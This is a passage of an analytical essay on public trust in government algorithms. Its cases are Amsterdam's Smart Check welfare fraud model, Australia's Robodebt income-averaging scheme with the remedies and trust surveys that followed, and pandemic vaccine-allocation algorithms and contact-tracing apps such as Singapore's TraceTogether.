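The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that did not deserve investigation, it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and deserving investigation, and the difference in false positive share between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

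But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did the model's bias against parents. Lighthouse Reports says such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation. That is slightly too strong, because a city can equalise both the second and fourth measures if it accepts missing more errors in one group. The table implies that about 47% of applications from Dutch people and 60% of those from foreigners deserved investigation. If the model had flagged both groups at the rate and accuracy it had for Dutch applicants, it would have caught 44% of the problem applications from Dutch people but only 35% of those from foreigners, which would have drawn complaints of leniency towards foreigners.

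### The live pilot

The pilot ran from spring to summer 2023 and put nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. This time, a flag could lead to an investigation. According to the journalists' accounts, the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, which reversed the original bias.

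openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, gives a rosier account. There, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and to produce fewer false positives, and the bias test was merely inconclusive. Neither side's comparison with caseworkers is very secure. Although the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, so that the city could not compare them on the same applications. When the city reran its analyses for the journalists, it could not exactly reproduce its own earlier results either.

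The bias results may be better described as inconclusive. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants (an invented figure), a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men. The margin of error on that 3-point gap is about 3.5 points, so the reversal could be partly chance.

The excess of investigations would have been easier to fix. A model trained on a group where half the applications are suspicious will give scores that are too high in groups where fewer are. Raising the 0.56 threshold would have reduced the number of flags. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

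Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from Deloitte, the firm that had helped Toeslagen with its model ten years earlier.

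### What welfare recipients objected to

Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project. In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council told them to stop.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three main concerns. It considered some variables discriminatory, especially year of birth. It thought processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. And it objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

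The city acted on the first concern by removing age and some other variables. Changing the variables could not have resolved the other two. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%, which is plausible, since caseworkers flagged 7% and more than half of the investigations found nothing. Fraud that rare is hard to find without bothering innocent people. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a model that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would flag about 73 people, two-thirds of them innocent.

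The city also offered little democratic control. Members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check in the month the pilot was due to start, after staff had worked on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

The city says on its website that citizen participation played a crucial role. Participation did improve the model, but the people consulted had asked the city to drop the model, and the city went ahead. The city also abolished the Participation Council in 2024 and barred its former members from joining a new advisory council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). No evidence links these decisions to Smart Check, but welfare recipients might still wonder about a connection when deciding whether to take part in the next consultation.

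### Bad results or a distrusted institution

Smart Check may have ended because the model did not work, but the dates suggest that welfare recipients would have rejected any such model from this institution. The council rejected the model two months before the test that revealed its bias against foreigners and men, and more than a year before the pilot, so neither result can have been the reason. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters, "We distrusted it from the start." De Koning also doubts that the whole council would ever have supported it.

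Distrust of Dutch welfare offices long predates their use of algorithms. In 1984 Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, lost her benefits because a neighbour who worked at the welfare office had secretly recorded a male friend's visits. She won in court, but investigators kept broad powers.

But the council may not have spoken for everyone. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare at the end of 2024, and advocates tend to hear from those the system has treated worst. Nobody seems to have asked the others, who might have accepted Smart Check. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which summarises a study of benefit recipients, suggests otherwise, since even a right of appeal hardly reduced their opposition to AI in welfare.

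It is also unclear whether their objection was to the institution. When asked about caseworkers' bias, Van der Vliet replied that the council had always said caseworkers discriminated. If distrust of officials made machines attractive, as substitution predicts, she should have been open to a model. Transfer would explain why she disliked both. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, argued for amplification when he said that such a system lets officials "hide themselves behind digital walls". The dispute between the council and the city can't show which effect was at work, because nobody measured how much worse the council thought the model was than the caseworkers.

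A third possibility is that they objected to the purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city and urged it to end the project, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. If recipients welcomed such an algorithm from the same welfare department, their objection would be to fraud-hunting rather than to the department. A survey could test this by randomly varying whether officials or a model did the work, and whether the aim was to catch errors or to find people missing out on welfare.

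The city continued the project in 2022 despite recipients' views, then stopped it in 2023 because of the results. But the bad results alone don't seem to fully explain the decision. One problem had an easy fix, the evidence of bias was uncertain, and the alternative was a human process that the city's own test had found to be biased. That process continues, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on it. Groot Wassink gave a partly political explanation, saying that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing. After the childcare scandal, an alderman could defend biased caseworkers more easily than a possibly biased algorithm.

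### The algorithm register

Before the pilot, Amsterdam entered Smart Check in a public algorithm register. The city had opened its register in 2020, and the national one followed in December 2022. Each entry describes a system's purpose, the data it uses, how people supervise it and which risk assessments the agency has done. This disclosure directly addresses the court's complaint about SyRI.

In June 2023, the national audit office told parliament that the national algorithm register was still sparsely filled (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2023). Some ministries kept their own registers and did not consistently link them to the national one. Nobody had a central overview of how many algorithms the government used, so the auditors could not estimate what percentage met their standards.

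Entries can also become outdated. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as *Researchworthiness*, a machine translation of a word meaning "worth investigating", and marks it as out of use. Yet the version last changed in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the project, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. It omits the pilot's results, so someone relying on it would think Amsterdam had abandoned a model that worked.

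There is little sign that ordinary citizens use the registers. In the Amsterdam survey of May 2023, 94% of respondents had never heard of the algorithm register. After reading a short explanation, 39% said they would use it and 45% were unsure. The respondents had agreed to answer questions about algorithms, so awareness in the rest of the city was probably no higher.

Specialists do use these registers. Bits of Freedom consulted the national register, among other public documents, for *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), which checked whether the ten largest municipalities were obeying data protection law. Citizens might benefit from such work without opening the register themselves. But Smart Check's problems were not discovered through the register. Lighthouse Reports requested the city's documents and code in January 2023, before Smart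 Check's entry appeared, and could test the model only because the city ran the analyses for it.

One respondent in the Amsterdam survey pointed out that the register would be useful to them only if they already knew an algorithm had been involved in a decision about them, which a register of systems can't show.

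## Australia's Robodebt and trust after an unlawful automated scheme

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, gave officials a smaller role than the Dutch benefits department did, because a computer calculated the debts. Between 2015 and 2019 the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing it money. Some of them went without food or took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

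The government later repaid the money, agreed to two compensation settlements and held a public inquiry. Official surveys have measured trust in the welfare agency since 2019, so they are a rare, if imperfect, way to test whether such remedies restore trust.

### How averaging produced false debts

Centrelink, which pays most Australian benefits, bases each payment on what the recipient earned that fortnight. The tax office's records often showed only a person's annual earnings. Robodebt divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight, a method called income averaging.

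Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits. She truthfully tells Centrelink that she is earning nothing.

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Total for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |

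The yearly total is right, but half of her wages now fall in a period when she had none. To see how this becomes a debt, take some simplified, invented rules: the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. With no earnings, she is entitled to the full A$600. With averaged earnings of A$1,000, she would be entitled to only

600 − 0.6 × (1,000 − 150) = A$90

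The system would therefore conclude that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$510 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$6,630. She owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. In Austaxpolicy, the social policy professor Peter Whiteford explains that many benefit recipients don't, especially students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Averaging could also miss real overpayments. Under the same rules, someone on benefits all year who hid A$300 of earnings every other fortnight would owe A$1,170, but averaging her earnings to A$150 a fortnight would produce no debt.

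An agency that claims a debt normally has to show that the debt exists, but Robodebt in effect reversed this. Centrelink told people about the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct their income. If they didn't reply or couldn't prove what they had earned each fortnight, it could use the average. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A former waiter might therefore need payslips from a café that had closed years earlier.

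The system used only division and subtraction, not machine learning, so anyone with a calculator could have reproduced the result. The calculation was much easier to understand than Amsterdam's fraud model, but Centrelink could have explained it fully to the woman in the example and still sent her a false bill.

### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the plan would need new legislation. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017, though he told ANU Reporter in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had thought at the time, "they can’t possibly have done that".

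Some recipients won appeals at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions. Numerous first-tier tribunal decisions rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But the tribunal did not normally publish these decisions, and each one settled only the case before it, so the department could accept a loss, cancel that person's debt and keep sending the same letters to everyone else.

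In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient whose debt relied on income averaging, and the Federal Court declared by consent that the debt was invalid. Because it conceded, the government never had to defend the method at a full trial. That month it also announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

### Repayment, inquiry and named officials

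Victims also filed a class action in November 2019. In June 2020, Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised in parliament for any hurt or harm the scheme had caused. A year after the filing, the government settled, agreeing to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to provide A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The A$112 million also had to cover legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

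A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The Commission's report concluded that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method became government policy. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she says she was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public interest.

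The findings led to an appeal in September 2024 against the first settlement. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, and the Federal Court of Australia (2026) approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share the money, an average of A$3,800 each. They had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive anything, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The remedy, like the scheme, required recipients to respond to a notice about money from the government, and people who had learned to dread such letters may have been less likely to open it.

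The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints from the public, its inspector found the refusal flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

The investigation that followed found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six, both former senior public servants. Mark Withnell intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). Serena Wilson misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, during an inquiry in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including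 Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. One victim called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*.

### A legal framework still in preparation

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to monitor and audit the systems for fairness, bias and usability. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported.

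Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In 2026 the government again asked the Attorney-General to develop the framework, this time as one of five AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In September 2026 her department was still consulting.

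That month Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill. According to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), it would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome, let humans override the computer and strengthen oversight. The government is unlikely to support it.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which guides officials who commission new laws, already requires express legislative authority for any system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation. Such a requirement could have forced ministers to defend Robodebt in parliament before it started. But parliament can also authorise a bad method. If it had legalised averaging in 2015, the woman in the example would still have received the same false bill, and it would have been lawful.

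New laws are already authorising more automation. In June 2026, parliament debated a National Disability Insurance Scheme bill that would let computers make even discretionary decisions about a disabled person's support. According to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026), the bill lacked safeguards that could prevent another Robodebt.

### Did trust in Centrelink fall and recover?

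The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the federal civil service, has surveyed trust in public services since March 2019. It ran eight waves up to June 2021 and has surveyed about 1,000 people a month since. The table below uses financial years (July to June) and combines data from the Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2023), its later annual reports and, for Centrelink in 2023–24, Government News' *Trust in public services stable*.

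| Financial year | Public: can trust Australian public services | Centrelink users: Centrelink is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 (from March) | 58% | 54% |
| 2019–20 | 59% | 57% |
| 2020–21 | 64% | 66–67% |
| 2021–22 | 61% | 63% |
| 2022–23 | 61% | 63% |
| *New answer scale* | | |
| 2023–24 | 58% | 59% |
| 2024–25 | 62% | Higher (see below) |

The survey can't show how far trust fell when the scheme began, because Robodebt had already been running for about four years by March 2019. The 54% for Centrelink in that first year may reflect the scheme, but it may also reflect long queues or the hardship many Centrelink users are facing. The commission estimated that satisfaction with Centrelink in 2022–23 would have been 66% instead of 63% if its users had been as satisfied with life, and as trusting of other people, as the users of other services.

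Trust among Centrelink users then rose by 12 or 13 points in two years, twice as much as among the general public. The rise can't be confidently attributed to the government's decisions to concede the Amato case and begin repaying debts, because the pandemic began in the same period. The government temporarily doubled the unemployment payment, approximately, and many people who had never received a Robodebt letter claimed benefits for the first time. Trust in the tax office among its own users also rose by 11 points over the same two years, from 74% to 85%. *Australians became more satisfied with federal public services* (Grattan, 2020) reported that satisfaction with federal services as a whole had already risen from 69% to 78% between February and June 2020, before the repayments started in July.

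The apparent fall after 2022–23 probably reflects a change in the survey scale. The commission replaced its seven-point scale with a five-point one, which removed "somewhat agree" and pushed more people into the neutral category. When it adjusted the old figures to match, overall trust in 2022–23 dropped from 61% to 58%. The same three-percentage-point correction would put Centrelink at about 60% in 2022–23, close to the following year's 59%.

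This adjustment makes it hard to tell whether the Royal Commission's report, published in July 2023, damaged trust. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Technical Appendix 2024-2025* (2025), the method assumes that real trust did not change between the period up to September 2023 and the months from November onwards. The correction would therefore hide a lasting fall caused by the report. On the old, uncorrected scale, trust in public services was 62% in the quarter before the report and 60% in the quarter after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

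### Who became more trusting

Trust rose in 2024–25, at least among the public as a whole. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) reports an increase of more than five points in "trust and/or satisfaction" for Centrelink, so trust itself may have risen by less.

The commission also made it easier for respondents to select the services they had used, which raised the share who selected Centrelink from roughly 35% to 41%. These extra users may have had milder opinions, but more than 90% of them would have had to be positive about Centrelink to raise the figure from 59% to 64% by themselves. That seems implausible, so at least some of the improvement must have come from people who would have selected Centrelink anyway.

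Trust in public services generally did not rise for everyone:

| Group | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 61% | 70% |
| Aged 65 and over | 60% | 60% |
| Finished Year 12 | 60% | 65% |
| Left school before Year 12 | 49% | 48% |
| Earning A$1,250 a week or more | 65% | 69% |
| Earning less than that | 59% | 59% |

Trust in public services rose most among young adults, many of whom were still at school when Robodebt was running. It did not rise among people with low earnings or little schooling, who are more likely to depend on benefits. The better results for Centrelink seem to conflict with this, but the questions were different. Someone can find that Centrelink answers the phone faster and still distrust public services in general.

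### Whether the remedies restored legitimacy

The timing of the changes in trust is weak evidence that the remedies raised it. Trust rose with the first repayments, but the pandemic can explain that rise. It stayed flat in 2022–23, when the Royal Commission held its public hearings, and rose again in 2024–25, before the government agreed to the second settlement.

When people explained why their trust had risen, they most often mentioned shorter waits, better online services, clearer communication and helpful staff. Services Australia's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) says the agency, which runs Centrelink, answered calls 22% faster than in the previous year after receiving extra money for staff. The agency still missed its targets for customer satisfaction and for serving people within 15 minutes, according to the national audit office (ANAO). Better service seems to have done more for trust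 than the inquiry did. However, the inquiry and repayments may have prevented a further fall in trust, which can't be measured with a survey.

The average is also a very poor measure of victims' trust. Centrelink had 8.9 million customers in 2024–25. If 450,000 of them had received false debts, victims would be about 5% of customers. Even if the experience had cut the share of victims who trust Centrelink by 40 points, overall trust would be only 2 points lower. Centrelink could therefore regain its old rating without regaining any victim's trust. The commission warns that some people distrust government too much to answer the survey.

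Trustworthiness is also only part of perceived legitimacy. The survey doesn't cover whether people think Centrelink has the right to demand repayment, or whether they would believe its next debt letter. Respondents were among the least satisfied with how clearly services explain their decisions, which is a poor sign for an agency that once sent out false bills.

### Whom people blamed

Most of the public anger over Robodebt seems to have been directed at people rather than the automated system. The hundreds of complaints to the anti-corruption watchdog were demands to investigate named individuals. Nathan Knox, a victim who brought the second case, said that Australians could now "demand respect and fairness, especially from their government" (The Nightly, *Robodebt scandal*). Attorney-General Michelle Rowland blamed ministers, attributing the harm to the "heartless and disastrous policies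 of the former Liberal government", which her own party had defeated in 2022 (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*).

These are the views of litigants, complainants and a political rival. No national poll seems to have asked ordinary recipients how they divide the blame among the computer, Centrelink and ministers. Their answers would help to interpret the trust figures. If people mainly blamed ministers, the change of government may have removed much of the grievance, and Centrelink could regain trust without doing much to earn it.

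Blaming people could also explain why Robodebt did not leave Australians unusually wary of government AI. In the OECD's 2025 survey, Australians were more confident than the OECD average about all six outcomes of government AI, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust*. The share with high or moderately high trust in the federal government had risen from 38% in 2021 to 51%. But people may not think of a faulty division as AI, and confidence could have been higher without the scandal.

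A better study would start from government records of who received the debts. Researchers could compare those people's trust in Centrelink today with that of similar recipients whose files the scheme had not reached by November 2019. They could then show everyone the same new debt letter, telling half of each group that an official had calculated the debt and the other half that a computer had. If the victims doubted the letter more than the comparison group did, and by the same margin whether an official or a computer was said to have calculated the debt, that would fit transfer. A wider margin for the computer would fit amplification.

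## Contact-tracing apps and vaccine allocation in the pandemic

Australians could not opt out of Robodebt, but many governments introduced voluntary contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic, so uptake is some evidence of whether people will adopt a state's technology. The pandemic also led to an experiment that compared a human decision with an automated one and measured trust in the decision-maker.

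### Teachers, prisoners and the vaccine queue

In early 2021 vaccine was scarce, and some authorities used algorithms to decide whose turn it was. Bavaria's algorithm put older people first, but it gave some younger people who qualified because of their health or work a random number between 80 and 100 in place of their age. A 35-year-old nurse would therefore usually rank above an 80-year-old. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact them individually.

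Lünich and Kieslich (2022) describe this case in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference* and report an experiment on how Germans judge such decisions. They surveyed 1,602 members of an online panel between 26 March and 12 April 2021, using quotas to make the sample resemble the population in age, gender and education.

Each respondent read about a vaccination plan. The researchers randomly varied whether the plan was drawn up by STIKO, the expert commission that recommends vaccine priorities in Germany, or by a computer system. They also varied whether teachers or prisoners came first. Respondents had already rated how they would feel about each group getting priority, and they rated priority for teachers (4.31 out of 5) far higher than priority for prisoners (2.09).

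Before reading about the plan, people rated their trust in the decider on four statements, such as that its decisions were reliable. Afterwards they rated the plan's legitimacy on four more statements: that they accepted the decision, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it. Lünich and Kieslich expected trust to soften the reaction to an unwelcome decision, and to do so more when the computer decided.

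| | Effect on legitimacy (1–5 scale) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners first instead of teachers | −0.66 | 0.06 |
| Each extra point of trust in the decider | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Softening of the prisoner penalty per point of trust | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same, when STIKO decided | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| The same, when the computer decided | −0.03 | 0.07 |

Putting prisoners first lowered legitimacy from about 3.3 to 2.7. Trust did not detectably reduce this penalty, and STIKO and the computer did not differ in this respect. The estimates are fairly imprecise, so the data are still compatible with a penalty of about 0.9 points among the least trusting people and 0.4 among the most trusting.

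More surprisingly, trust in the decider had no effect on how legitimate people rated its plan, which is hard to reconcile with most research on trust and acceptance. One reason may be that two of the four statements used to measure legitimacy are about agreement and satisfaction. Someone can think that STIKO has every right to set priorities and still disagree that prisoners should come first. The score is therefore closer to approval of the result than to perceived legitimacy. Even so, I would expect people who trust the decider to approve a little more, so the result needs replicating.

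Trust in AI strongly predicted support for using computers to distribute vaccine (0.67 points per point of trust), but it did not predict how legitimate people found the decision itself. The results therefore don't support the researchers' claim that trusting an algorithm generally makes its decisions seem more legitimate.

### How near this comes to a test of amplification

Unlike most studies of government AI, the experiment included a version in which humans made the decision, and participants answered a question about trust before they read the description. However, the analysis used trust in STIKO for people who read about STIKO and trust in the computer for everyone else, instead of trust in the same agency for both groups.

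Lünich and Kieslich's hypothesis was also more complicated than amplification. They asked whether trust makes an unpopular decision easier to accept, and whether this depends on who decides. Their final model could not have detected simple amplification, because it appears to have fixed the effect of trust (−0.01) to be the same in both groups. It also appears to have fixed the prisoner penalty to be the same in both.

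The researchers conclude that it did not matter who decided. The best evidence is that the baseline legitimacy ratings were almost identical, at 3.39 for STIKO and 3.36 for the computer. This suggests that the average AI penalty was negligible, though an average can't distinguish between the three hypotheses.

The same public data may allow a better test. The questionnaire seems to have asked everyone about their trust in STIKO, including those who later read about the computer. A researcher could check whether people who distrusted STIKO rated the computer's plan better or worse relative to STIKO's. The test would still be imperfect because the computer was described as replacing the commission, not working for it.

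### How contact-tracing apps worked

Contact-tracing apps record which phones have been near each other and warn people who may have caught the virus, but they do not make AI decisions. In England the warning was only advice and did not legally require people to stay at home.

Most apps used Bluetooth to exchange codes with nearby phones, but they differed in where the codes were matched, as Li, Cobb and colleagues (2020) explain in *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* Suppose Ana sits near Ben on a train and tests positive two days later. In a centralized system, her phone sends the codes it has collected to a government server, which identifies Ben's code and warns him. In a decentralized system, the server only publishes the codes that Ana's phone has broadcast. Ben's phone downloads the list and finds the match itself, so the authorities never learn that they met.

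Storing contact-tracing data on a central server lets health officials see whom to follow up, but hackers could break into the server or the government could use the data for something else. Decentralized storage keeps users anonymous to the server, but officials can't tell how many warnings went out, and a technically skilled user might work out who infected them. Google and Apple built their shared system on the decentralized model.

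### Trust in government and uptake

Early studies could only measure people's intentions, because most countries had no app yet. *Acceptability of App-Based Contact Tracing for COVID-19*, a 2020 survey in several countries, found that people who trusted their national government less were also less willing to install an app. But people can easily tell a researcher they would install an app and then not do it.

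In *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*, Horvath, Banducci and colleagues (2022) asked people to report their actual use. They surveyed the same 2,500 adults in England in July 2020, November 2020 and March 2021. In November, about two months after the decentralized NHS app launched, 41% said they were using it.

Trust in government did not predict who these early users were, but concern about privacy did, as did whether friends, family and colleagues thought the app was a good idea. Because the analysis held these other opinions constant when estimating the effect of trust, some of that effect may appear as an effect of privacy concern.

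By March, 12% of the early users had stopped, and 7% of the others had started. The new users trusted the government more, but there were only 98 of them, and the researchers used trust ratings from the same survey in which people reported the new use. Horvath and colleagues suspect that the worsening epidemic and the early success of the vaccination programme played a part. More than a third of non-users in November said they had no suitable phone, which more trust could not have changed.

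In Singapore, people with more confidence in the government were more likely to adopt TraceTogether, the national contact-tracing app, according to a 2021 study summarised in *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*. Of the study's respondents, 54.3% had downloaded the app.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, looked at why trust might matter. They measured 626 TraceTogether users' trust in January and February 2021. That August they asked about privacy concerns, the benefits of TraceTogether, and whether people would go on using it if they didn't have to. In standard deviations, the main effects were:

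| Route from trust to willingness | Effect of trust | Effect on willingness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less concern about privacy | −0.39 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| More belief in the benefits | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Trust reduced worries about privacy, but those worries hardly affected willingness. Trust seems to have raised willingness about five times as much by making people think the app was useful as by easing those worries. These results are again based on stated intentions, among people who already had the app or token.

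### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 and later added a token for people without smartphones. In June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, promised that the government would use the data "purely for contact tracing. Period." (Vulcan Post, 2021).

On 4 January 2021 a junior minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Reuters pointed out in *Singapore COVID-19 contact-tracing data accessible to police* (2021) that this contradicted the scheme's privacy statement. The police had already used the data in a murder case. The next day Balakrishnan told parliament that he "had not thought of" the law that gives police this power when he made the promise (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether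 Data*, 2021). Teo Yi-Ling, a security researcher quoted in RSIS's *Coronavirus* (2021), said citizens felt they had been "baited and switched".

Within a month, Parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, according to the government statement *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (MDDI, 2021). Officials who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both, and agencies had to delete personal data after the pandemic. The law narrowed a power that the police already had, but it did not restore the original promise. The opposition politician Sylvia Lim argued in parliament that the government could have avoided the furore by being clear from the start (*COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, 2021).

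The government eventually erased the data, except for what police had used in the murder case, according to ZDNET's *Singapore removes personal data collected for COVID-19 contact tracing*.

The affair had no visible effect on enrolment. *Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the July 2020 figure below, and *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (Balakrishnan, 2021) gives the one for April 2021. The other figures come from the government statements already mentioned.

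| Date | Share of people enrolled |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 40% |
| 5 January 2021, the day after the disclosure | 78% |
| 1 February 2021 | Over 80% |
| 30 April 2021 | 92% of those over 6 |

Mothership (2021) reported that in the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their TraceTogether data, while more than 390,000 joined the programme. By the end of April 2021, only 1,155 people had asked to leave. *Data on number of requests to de-register from TraceTogether programme* (Teo, 2022) gives a total of about 5,900 requests from January 2021 to April 2022.

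Balakrishnan inferred that Singaporeans trusted the system and the police. But uptake of TraceTogether rose rapidly after the government announced in October 2020 that people would have to use it to check in at public venues. In early 2021 people could still scan a code at the door instead, but by June they needed TraceTogether to enter a restaurant or shopping mall. In July 2020, when use was voluntary, uptake was about the same as in England that November. In Germany, where the contact-tracing app stayed voluntary, 25.4 million people, about 30% of the population, were using it in February 2021 (*How Identification With the Social Environment and With the Government*).

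Enrolment figures also don't capture less visible ways of refusing. Some people kept the app but switched off Bluetooth, so it couldn't trace their contacts. One woman Kang and colleagues interviewed liked the token because she could leave it at home.

Opinion does seem to have soured. Huang and colleagues interviewed 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021 and used software to score how positive or negative their comments were. The comments about concerns were most negative in January 2021. Such software only adds up the scores of individual words, so the measure is crude, but the timing fits. Yet by mid-February, 93 of the 99 older adults and 100 of the 116 younger adults interviewed were using TraceTogether. If acceptance means use, it was still rising when opinion of the scheme was lowest.

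Existing trust may have influenced how people reacted to the news. A 24-year-old woman who distrusted the government told Kang and colleagues that she felt betrayed. A 56-year-old man who trusted it thought only criminals needed to worry. But the interviews took place more than a year later, so the news may have caused some of her distrust.

### Whether privacy design made up for low trust

Experiments give little support to the idea that people who avoid a contact-tracing app because they distrust the government would find an app more appealing if it sent the government less data.

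In 2020, Li and colleagues showed each of 1,963 Americans one version of a contact-tracing app and asked whether they would install it. The researchers randomly varied whether matching was centralized, whether the app used location data, who provided the app, and whether the description warned of a security risk. Because each person saw only one version, the choice resembled the real one, where a country or state offers a single app.

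About 59% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that they would install the app, and its design made very little difference. They slightly preferred apps that collected location data, apparently because these could show where infections were concentrated. Warnings about hackers, or about other users identifying infected people, made the app seem riskier but did not significantly lower willingness to install it. The only warning that did was that somebody could use the data for another purpose, as happened in Singapore.

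Results from other experiments conflict on data storage. In *Decentralized is not risk-free* (2020), most of 208 Americans preferred a central server. But Li and colleagues note that that study's descriptions mentioned the main risk of decentralized apps and omitted the danger of a data breach, which is greater with a central server. Studies that asked people to choose between several designs have also reached opposite conclusions, according to the review in *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022).

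None of these results directly shows whether good design compensates for distrust of government. Li and colleagues, for instance, measured general concern about privacy but not trust in government. Design could have a small effect on average but a large one among people who distrust the government, if they are a minority.

People who distrust the government may not believe its description of a contact-tracing app, in which case better privacy can't reassure them. England's NHS app did its matching on people's phones and shared as little data as possible, yet many people thought the police could see what it collected. Apparently about three-quarters of them didn't use the app, compared with 59% of the whole sample. Participants in an earlier British experiment, in June 2020, cared little about privacy features. Horvath and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the experiment told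 them exactly how the app would handle data, whereas the public had to work it out.

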